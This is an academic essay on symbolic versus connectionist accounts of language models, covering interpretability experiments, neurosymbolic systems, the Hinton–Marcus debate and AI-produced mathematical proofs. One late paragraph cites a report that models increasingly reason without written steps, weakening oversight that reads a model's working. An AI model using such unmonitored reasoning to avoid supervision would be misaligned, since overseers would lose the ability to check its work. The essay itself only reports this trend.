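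These results limit the comparison between binding identifiers and addresses. The mechanism looks almost exact in experiments with two or three items. In longer lists, position becomes an imprecise cue, and the model combines it with the name and the direct pointer, whereas a Lisp program would need only one of the three.

### Attention heads that handle variables

Tags connect particular items, but a rule must also apply to items the model has never seen together. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third. After "dog lamp dog" and "tree cup tree", the model should complete "ink shoe" with "ink", because the pattern is ABA. With an ABB pattern, the answer would be "shoe". The words were arbitrary, so associations between them did not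 help. The model was right 95 per cent of the time.

Yang and colleagues traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, which are units that carry out attention in parallel within each layer.

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* connect the third word of each example to the earlier word that matches it. They pass on mainly where the match was and little about which word it was, so the result works like the variable A or B.
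2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the examples to predict which variable comes next.
3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that has the role of this variable in the unfinished example, much as a program looks up the value stored under a variable's name.

To separate variables from words, Yang and colleagues used pairs of examples such as "dog lamp dog" and "lamp dog dog". Both end in "dog", which is A in the first and B in the second. When they copied the output of an abstraction or induction head from one run to the other, the model's scores shifted towards the answer for the other pattern. Switching off the most important heads in any one group quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas they had to switch off almost all of the least important heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

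This is the closest match so far to a classical account of rules, but it comes from one model and two simple patterns. The variables were also imperfect, because the outputs of the first two groups of heads still carried traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest these traces might explain why the content of an argument can influence a model's judgement of its form.

### When shallow cues are enough

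Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch on similar patterns to see when such mechanisms develop. To test for them, they took an ABA example, subtracted the average vector for a third word in the role of A, and added the average vector for a third word in the role of B. The "flip rate" is how often the model then gives the answer for ABB, or gives the answer for ABA after the opposite edit to an ABB example.

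| Words in the vocabulary | Rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

More varied training data therefore made the models more likely to develop a variable they could apply to any word. Li and Webb measured each model when it first reached 95 per cent accuracy. With much longer training, flip rates also rose sharply for the vocabularies of 50 and 100 words.

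In another experiment, some words appeared only as A during training and others only as B. When this applied to every word, a model could solve the task by memorising each word's role. Its accuracy on ordinary test questions was still close to perfect, but the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to nearly zero.

Li and Webb then reversed the words' roles. Models with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, which confirms that they had relied on the words rather than the rule. Models with larger vocabularies still answered correctly, so a low flip rate may not always mean a model has missed the rule.

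The design of the network mattered much less. Flip rates stayed at 100 per cent in transformers that used the same weights for queries, keys and values, and averaged about 90 per cent when a small network replaced the dot product in attention. Even networks with no attention showed the same pattern. So although attention resembles looking up an address in memory, symbolic mechanisms seem able to develop without it.

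The small models also applied the rule differently from Llama 3. They had abstraction heads but no induction or retrieval heads. Their later layers gradually rotated the vectors for the two candidate words until the right one was in position for output. Two networks can therefore follow the same rule and represent the same variable but carry out the remaining steps differently.

### Roles that a list of concepts leaves out

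The parts of a vector that are easiest to put into words may carry little of this structure. The Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at each layer, returns a set of words without showing how they fit together. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the part of the vector that the lens can read contains who did what to whom. They gave Qwen3.6 27B and two Gemma 3 models sentences about events such as a doctor treating someone, and varied the order of the participants and the grammatical construction so that neither could reveal the roles.

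A simple linear readout identified the roles almost perfectly from the full vectors in all three models. It did worse on the part of the vectors that the lens can read than on a random part of the same size. Dawlah and colleagues also pushed the vectors along a direction for "the one who acts". This could change which participant the model named, but it altered the binding itself no more than control pushes of the same strength did. Removing the most active directions that the lens can read damaged binding in one of the Gemma models but had no specific effect on it in the other two models.

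We would expect roughly this result if models bind words to roles with something like a tensor product. The product of *doctor* and a role need not point in the same direction as *doctor* alone, so a lens that detects the directions of single words could easily miss it. The lens would list much the same concepts for "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor", although the model's full vectors for the two sentences differ.

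## What would reconcile the symbolic and connectionist accounts?

Both sides can find support inside a language model. A classicist can point to the attention heads that handle variables, and a connectionist to the traces of particular words that those variables still carry. There are five main proposals for reconciling the two accounts or ending the dispute. They differ mainly in where they locate the symbols:

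| Proposal | Where the symbols are |
|---|---|
| Implementation | In the network, as patterns in its vectors |
| Levels of analysis | In the description of the problem the network solves |
| External tools | In text, equations and programs that the network learns to use |
| Neurosymbolic systems | In a separate component joined to the network |
| Elimination | Nowhere in the theory of thinking |

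### Networks that implement symbol systems

Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized connectionism by saying that a successful network would merely implement a classical system. If they were right, then thinking requires symbols and networks can learn them, so both sides were partly right.

To show that a network implements a symbolic program, a researcher needs a translation φ from the network's states to the program's states. If *N* is a step of the network and *S* is the corresponding step of the program, then

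φ(*N*(**x**)) = *S*(φ(**x**))

must hold for every state **x** that the network reaches in use. In other words, running the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then running the program. Chalmers's experiment with passive sentences had this form. The decoder was φ, and for all 50 test sentences, the decoded output was the passive of the decoded input.

Language models offer some further evidence in the "function vectors" that Griffiths and colleagues describe. Researchers extract these vectors from a model's activity while it works through a few examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. If they add the vector for that task to the model's activity in a new context, the model gives opposites there too, without examples or instructions. A function vector therefore comes close to meeting Newell and Simon's requirement that an expression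 be able to designate a process the machine can carry out.

Boleda explains that a unit with continuous values can behave like a discrete symbol, depending on the range in which it operates. As the input to the function σ rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0.50 to 0.73, which is a graded response. As the input rises from 10 to 11, the output stays above 0.9999, so the unit acts like a switch that is on. In one translation network, changing a single neuron's activity at the word "supported" changed the French verb from the past tense to the present.

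Boleda also describes a circuit in a small version of GPT-2 that resembles a short program. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", one group of attention heads detects that "John" occurs twice. A second group stops later heads from attending to "John", and those heads copy the remaining name, "Mary". Griffiths and colleagues note that this circuit breaks if the syntax changes slightly, although its individual heads also take part in other tasks.

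The equation therefore holds for some inputs and fails for others. Language models, like people, are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. The symbolic program can't explain this error, but the vectors and their training might. A defender of implementation could reply that no physical machine follows its program perfectly, since even a Lisp machine's memory occasionally flips a bit, but such faults have nothing to do with what a list is about. For current models, errors that depend on content make Smolensky's view that symbols are an approximation more plausible than full implementation.

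### Symbols for the problem, vectors for the process

Griffiths and colleagues propose a division of labour based on the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of explanation for a mind or machine. The computational level describes the problem and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and processes that find or approximate that solution, and the implementation level describes the physical parts. For bird flight, aerodynamics explains why wings produce lift, while the study of feathers and muscles explains how a bird flies.

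Griffiths and colleagues place symbol systems at the computational level and neural networks at the algorithmic level. The rules of arithmetic, for example, determine that 7 + −6 × 3 is −11, which helps explain why a well-trained network gives that answer. But we can't tell from the rules whether the network applies them or reaches the answer in some other way. Griffiths and colleagues also warn against concluding that someone who reasons logically has logical formulas in their head.

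Each side has to give something up. Newell and Simon's hypothesis was about the processes inside an intelligent system, so a classicist who accepts this division can no longer say that intelligence requires symbols inside the system. Connectionists have to accept that their networks developed these abilities only after training on language, code and mathematics, so any full explanation of what the networks do has to include the symbol systems they learned to approximate.

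However, a huge table of arithmetic problems and their answers would have the same computational-level description as a network or a Lisp program that does arithmetic, so that description can't settle a dispute about mechanisms. Griffiths and colleagues accept that further research could show that networks implement symbols at the algorithmic level as well. They expect the truth to lie somewhere between full implementation and elimination. To find out where, they suggest comparing people and networks on errors, response times and ability to explain their answers, as well as accuracy.

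Smolensky gives a more specific account of the algorithmic level. In a lecture series at Microsoft Research, Smolensky, in *Towards Understandable Neural Networks for High Level AI Tasks*, asks exactly how vectors could be equivalent to symbol structures for the purposes of computation, at least in ideal cases such as a network of unlimited size. The resulting theory is called Gradient Symbolic Computation. It uses tensor products, but a position can hold a blend of symbols instead of just one. With the earlier vectors *cats* = (2, 1) and *dogs* = (0, 3), a subject that is 70 per cent cats and 30 per cent dogs has the filler

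0.7 × (2, 1) + 0.3 × (0, 3) = (1.4, 1.6)

An ordinary symbol structure is the special case in which every position holds 100 per cent of one symbol.

Some of the evidence for this theory comes from slips of the tongue. When people stumble over a tongue-twister, a consonant from the start of one syllable tends to move to the start of another rather than the end. A theory can't explain this without positions. The consonant is also more likely to replace a similar one, which is hard to explain unless the theory also includes similarity.

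Vectors could produce the first pattern if the roles for the starts of different syllables overlap. Suppose all role vectors have length 1, the roles for the starts of two syllables have a dot product of 0.5, and both are at right angles to the roles for the ends of syllables. When the network retrieves the consonant at the start of the first syllable, it gets that consonant's vector plus half the vector for the consonant that starts the second syllable, and nothing from the ends. Smolensky reports that simulations of Gradient Symbolic Computation reproduce both patterns.

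Equivalence in an unlimited network is an idealisation, similar to the Turing machine's endless tape in the theory of classical computation. Its relevance to real networks, which are finite, depends on how quickly errors shrink as the network grows and whether the remaining errors resemble human ones.

### Symbols on paper

Another proposal comes from a chapter on sequential thought in the 1986 volumes by Rumelhart, McClelland and their group. As Andrew Lampinen summarises it in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, people are naturally good at recognising patterns and poor at logic, so they write symbols down to turn a hard problem into a series of easy ones.

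To multiply 27 by 14, for instance, we write the numbers one above the other, recall that 4 × 7 is 28, write down the 8 and carry the 2. Because the structure of the problem is laid out on the page, we only have to recognise one familiar pattern at a time. After enough practice we can do simple cases in our heads, because we have learned to approximate the written method. On this view, what we do in our heads is an imperfect copy of working with real, written symbols.

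*Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues, 2021) draws on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce for its account of symbols. Peirce distinguished symbols from icons, which resemble what they stand for, and from indices, which have a physical connection to it, as smoke does to fire. A symbol stands for something only because its users agree that it does. Newell and Simon also held that a symbol's form is arbitrary, but Peirce stressed that the convention depends on its interpreters, who differ in background and ability. Santoro and colleagues therefore treat symbol use as a matter of degree and propose criteria for judging how well a system takes part in such conventions. These criteria do not require finding discrete tokens inside the system.

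Silver and Mitchell, in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023), take a similar position. They distinguish the brain activity that encodes the written word "peach" from the activity that encodes the concept. Reading the word produces both, while seeing a peach can activate the concept directly. In their view, symbols help people explain their thinking and limit the conclusions they draw, but thoughts are not made of symbols.

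The proposal needs evidence that whoever uses the tools is not also a classical symbol system. Lampinen points out that people are unreliable at formal reasoning. In his first study, participants worked through examples of cyclic groups, which include the arithmetic of a clock face, and then scored close to chance on questions about the general rules. Professional mathematicians publish mistakes too, and the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, attracted a long series of faulty proofs. So many errors by experts would be surprising if human reasoning consisted of exact operations on symbols.

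As a counterexample, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites experiments from his laboratory in which infants who heard examples of an abstract pattern recognised it in new material, long before they could use written symbols. This suggests that the ability to handle abstract patterns doesn't come from writing. But it is not good evidence for built-in symbols, because Li and Webb's small networks also learned patterns such as ABA for arbitrary words, provided their training was varied enough. A defender of the tool proposal can likewise argue that language models learned their internal variables from symbols that people had written.

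### Joining a network to a symbolic component

Marcus has argued for about thirty years that AI needs both neural networks and classical symbols. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he calls three classical ideas indispensable. The first is operations over variables, such as *y* = 3*x* + 2, which works for any number *x*. The second is structured representation, which distinguishes a horse riding an astronaut from an astronaut riding a horse. The third is a way to keep records of individuals separate from knowledge about kinds.

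This last idea concerns a weakness of distributed codes that is closely related to their main strength, which is generalising between similar things. It is often useful to generalise from chimpanzees to gorillas, but a network that learns where one person was born should not generalise that birthplace to people with similar vectors. Marcus predicted in 2001 that networks without separate records would make this kind of error, and he considers today's "hallucinations" an example.

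Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, describe a whole family of neurosymbolic systems. In the simplest kind, a language model translates a question into a logical formula, and a conventional program works out the answer. Others train the network *through* a logic program. DeepProbLog, for example, can learn to read handwritten digits from their sums alone. Suppose a network thinks one digit is a 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise a 7, and another is a 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise a 3. Only 1 and 2 add up to 3, so the program gives this sum a probability of

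0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63

If the correct sum is 3, training increases this product and therefore both probabilities, although nobody has labelled either digit.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn, according to Scientific American. Backpropagation needs an error that changes smoothly as the weights change, but a symbol either changes completely or not at all. In the DeepProbLog example, however, the probability of the sum changes smoothly, so the objection applies only to some designs.

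It is less clear whether the added symbols are worth having. In at least one major class of these systems, researchers inject symbolic information into the network's own processing, and Lappin (2025) finds the evidence that this improves performance "far from clear". Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told *Nature* that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake", as *Scientific American* reports. His view follows from his "bitter lesson", that general methods using ever more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Some people who work on combining the two approaches also object to joining separate parts. Munawar, a researcher at IBM, told *Communications of the ACM* that hybrids whose neural and symbolic systems merely communicate are "not the right approach".

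Belle and Marcus concede that a network trained with logical constraints may still violate them, or learn something other than what its designers intended. They think the neurosymbolic approach is probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.

### Dropping symbols from the theory

Geoffrey Hinton has often argued for the more radical view that thoughts don't have to consist of symbols just because speech and writing do. In a 2015 talk called "Aetherial Symbols", he compared the symbols of classical AI to the luminiferous aether, the medium that physicists once thought light needed to travel. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he says the brain holds no symbolic expressions, only large patterns of activity that interact with one another.

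Hinton also told Mounk that classical AI was wrong to start with deliberate reasoning, which is distinctly human, instead of perception, movement and intuition, which we share with other animals. He believes reasoning comes more easily once those are in place.

A theory that eliminates symbols has to explain everything they now explain, at least as well. This is difficult because symbolic descriptions have become quite useful to people who study networks. McCoy and colleagues used the idea of fillers and roles to choose their edits to GPT-OSS's vectors, and they could predict how the model would respond when they moved an adjective from one noun to another. Hinton's defenders can reply that these fillers and roles are themselves vectors, which the researchers added and subtracted. A complete theory of the vectors should also explain why roughly one edit in ten failed, which the symbolic description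 cannot do, but nobody has such a theory at present.

### The argument about engines

In 2018 Marcus published a critique of deep learning that called for combining it with symbolic methods, and LeCun replied on Twitter that it was "mostly wrong". That year Hinton told a G7 audience that building hybrids was like adding electricity to a gasoline engine instead of building an electric car. He later extended the comparison to a manufacturer who criticises electric motors for fifty years and then agrees to use them to inject the gasoline. Hinton was criticising designs in which a neural network handles perception and then passes its output to a symbolic system for reasoning.

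By 2022 the positions had moved closer together. Browning and LeCun wrote in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* that everyone in deep learning agrees human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. They saw the main question as whether engineers had to build this ability in or networks could learn it. They regarded symbols as cultural inventions for coordinating human activities, and thought a built-in symbolic module would force all reasoning through an unnecessary bottleneck. They wrote that a network's vectors should "probably not" count as discrete symbols.

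In his reply, also in Noema, Marcus treated this as a major concession. He denied ever having claimed that symbol manipulation must be innate. He holds that either symbol manipulation is innate or some other innate mechanism makes it possible to learn symbol manipulation. "A learned hybrid is still a hybrid", because how a system acquires an ability is a separate question from how the system works afterwards.

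Marcus is right to separate these questions. But the conclusion follows only if a network that has learned to manipulate symbols contains two kinds of mechanism. The attention heads that handle variables in Llama 3 are ordinary attention heads. If what they do is symbol manipulation, the network does it with the same operations it uses for everything else, so "hybrid" is a misleading word for the network.

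In 2025 Marcus claimed victory on different grounds. He pointed out that OpenAI's o3 could write and run Python programs, and that xAI's Grok 4 scored much higher on a difficult exam when it could use such tools. He also cited experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs under strict rules. Models that had to list the moves themselves failed at eight discs, while other researchers got much better results by letting models write code. Eight discs take 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves. A short program generates all of them without error, but a solver that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time will complete the list correctly only about 8 per cent of the time.

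This is good evidence that a network benefits from an exact tool. Whether it vindicates the neurosymbolic theory depends on whether the theory is about the whole system or the network alone. Marcus counts the network and the Python interpreter together as one neurosymbolic system, though he and Belle leave open whether an interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. Lampinen replies that the tool is as irrelevant to the network's own intelligence as a calculator is to a mathematician's. Marcus's account is correct as a description of the engineering, and Hinton was too dismissive of "putting programs inside". However, these systems differ from the hybrid Hinton mocked, because the network decides what to do and when to call the program.

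### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics should favour the symbolic account if anything does. A formal proof is a sequence of expressions, each following from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, can check every step. The role of Lean in AI mathematics has changed over three years:

| Year | Work | Role of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's system at the International Mathematical Olympiad | The system searched for its proofs in Lean |
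| 2025 | Systems that took on the same competition in natural language | None in the reasoning |
| 2026 | Proofs of open research problems | Checked some of the finished proofs |

In 2024, people had to translate the olympiad problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof could attempt them. A language model then suggested steps, while a search program explored possible sequences and Lean rejected invalid ones. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, combined a language model with a program for geometric deduction. Together, the two systems reached silver-medal standard. Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, presented them as a model for the field, and they fit his proposal well.

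Exact checking helps such a search greatly. Suppose a model proposes a correct step half the time. If a checker catches every mistake immediately, a proof of 1,000 steps takes about 2,000 proposed steps. Without a checker, the chance of getting all 1,000 steps right is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits.

A year later, systems that reasoned entirely in natural language reached gold-medal standard. Lampinen concludes that removing the requirement for formally verifiable steps improved performance. The later models were probably better in other ways too, so the improvement may not be due to that change alone. Still, the result shows that a network can do mathematics at this level without a separate symbolic component. It fits the tool proposal, because the models wrote their reasoning down in words and equations. It also fits the levels proposal, because the rules of valid proof define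 the task but not how a model should search. It doesn't show whether the models implemented symbols internally, because a written proof doesn't reveal how the vectors behind it work.

In 2026, AI moved from competition problems to open research problems. In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how the announcement shook the mathematical world. A language model also disproved the Jacobian conjecture. Lampinen notes that both results came from general-purpose models rather than systems designed for mathematics.

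The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was harder to find than to check. The conjecture says that if the derivatives of a polynomial map meet a certain condition, another polynomial map can undo it. A map refutes the conjecture if it meets the condition but sends two different points to the same place. Once someone has written down such a map, a computer algebra program can check it easily. Lampinen quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the counterexample.

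Other results are far too long to check by eye. OpenAI solved ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and according to Willison (2026), it also published versions in Lean. On October 6 it released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that this proof and some of the others had Lean certificates, but that people had yet to understand almost any of them. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, producing 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

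An author who made only one mistake per million lines would still make about 17 in a text of that length. We can trust such a proof because a classical symbol system checks it, treating every occurrence of an expression in exactly the same way. Together, the model and the checker fit Marcus's proposal. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, a specialist in computer-assisted proof, says companies see this combination of insight and precision as the key to general intelligence.

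The search for the proofs fits the tool proposal better. Lampinen cites the mathematician Paul Cohen, who said that to think productively, one must forget that every proof could be written in a formal language. Strict elimination fits least well, because without symbols nobody could say what these models had proved. Hinton could still argue that no symbols guided the search inside the network.

Models are also becoming less dependent on written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute discusses this trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) because it makes reading a model's working a less reliable way to supervise it. According to the institute's figures, reported in Chinese by 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes without writing out a solution, while the best earlier model managed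 only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

We would expect this under the tool proposal if networks gradually internalise the symbol systems they practise with. But it also makes that proposal harder to distinguish from implementation, since more of the computation now happens without external symbols. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of successive steps before it has to write something. To complete a longer derivation without writing, it must combine steps or work on several at once, and the resulting procedure may look quite unlike the written method.

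### What any reconciliation has to explain

All five proposals have to account for exact identity over long derivations. If *x* appears in lines 1 and 1,000 of a proof, it must be the same *x*. Lean guarantees this. Writing out tokens helps a network achieve it, because the model continues from each token's standard vector, which has much the same effect as Plate's clean-up memory. There is no obvious equivalent of this clean-up for the vectors between one token and the next. A model that solves a 40-minute problem without writing must either correct its errors internally or use a method in which they do not build up, and researchers would need to find out which.

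A related requirement is true variables, which would let a rule such as *y* = 3*x* + 2 work equally reliably for every number, including numbers that never occurred in training. The variables found in language models so far fall short of this. A hybrid system gets true variables from its program, but the network still has to put the right values in them. If the network confuses two people when translating a question into logic, the solver's answer will be about the wrong person, even though its reasoning is valid.

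A reconciliation also needs an account of how networks learn symbolic structure and compute with it. The formula that McCoy and colleagues fitted describes the finished vectors, not the process that produces them. Griffiths and colleagues point out that language models train extensively on symbol systems, sometimes with feedback from symbolic checkers. Such training may be essential, or a better learning method might not need it. Marcus is right that learning requires something built in, but convolution and attention are built in too, and neither is a symbol system.

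Finally, researchers need an agreed test for when one system implements another, a problem that Griffiths and colleagues describe as partly philosophical. The equation φ(*N*(**x**)) = *S*(φ(**x**)) is not enough if φ can be any function. Suppose a network only stores its input and counts its steps. A sufficiently powerful φ could take the input and the count, run the Lisp program for that many steps itself, and return the result as the network's state. By that standard, almost anything that can store information and count would implement Lisp.

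A useful test would therefore require φ to be simple and fixed in advance. The equation should hold for new combinations of familiar parts, and changing the network's state to one that φ translates differently should change its behaviour to match. McCoy and colleagues' DISCOVER method already applies much of this test, and language models mostly pass. Nobody has settled how many failures an implementation may have, so the same mix of successful and failed edits can support either the classicist's view that the network implements a symbol system or Smolensky's view that it only approximates one.
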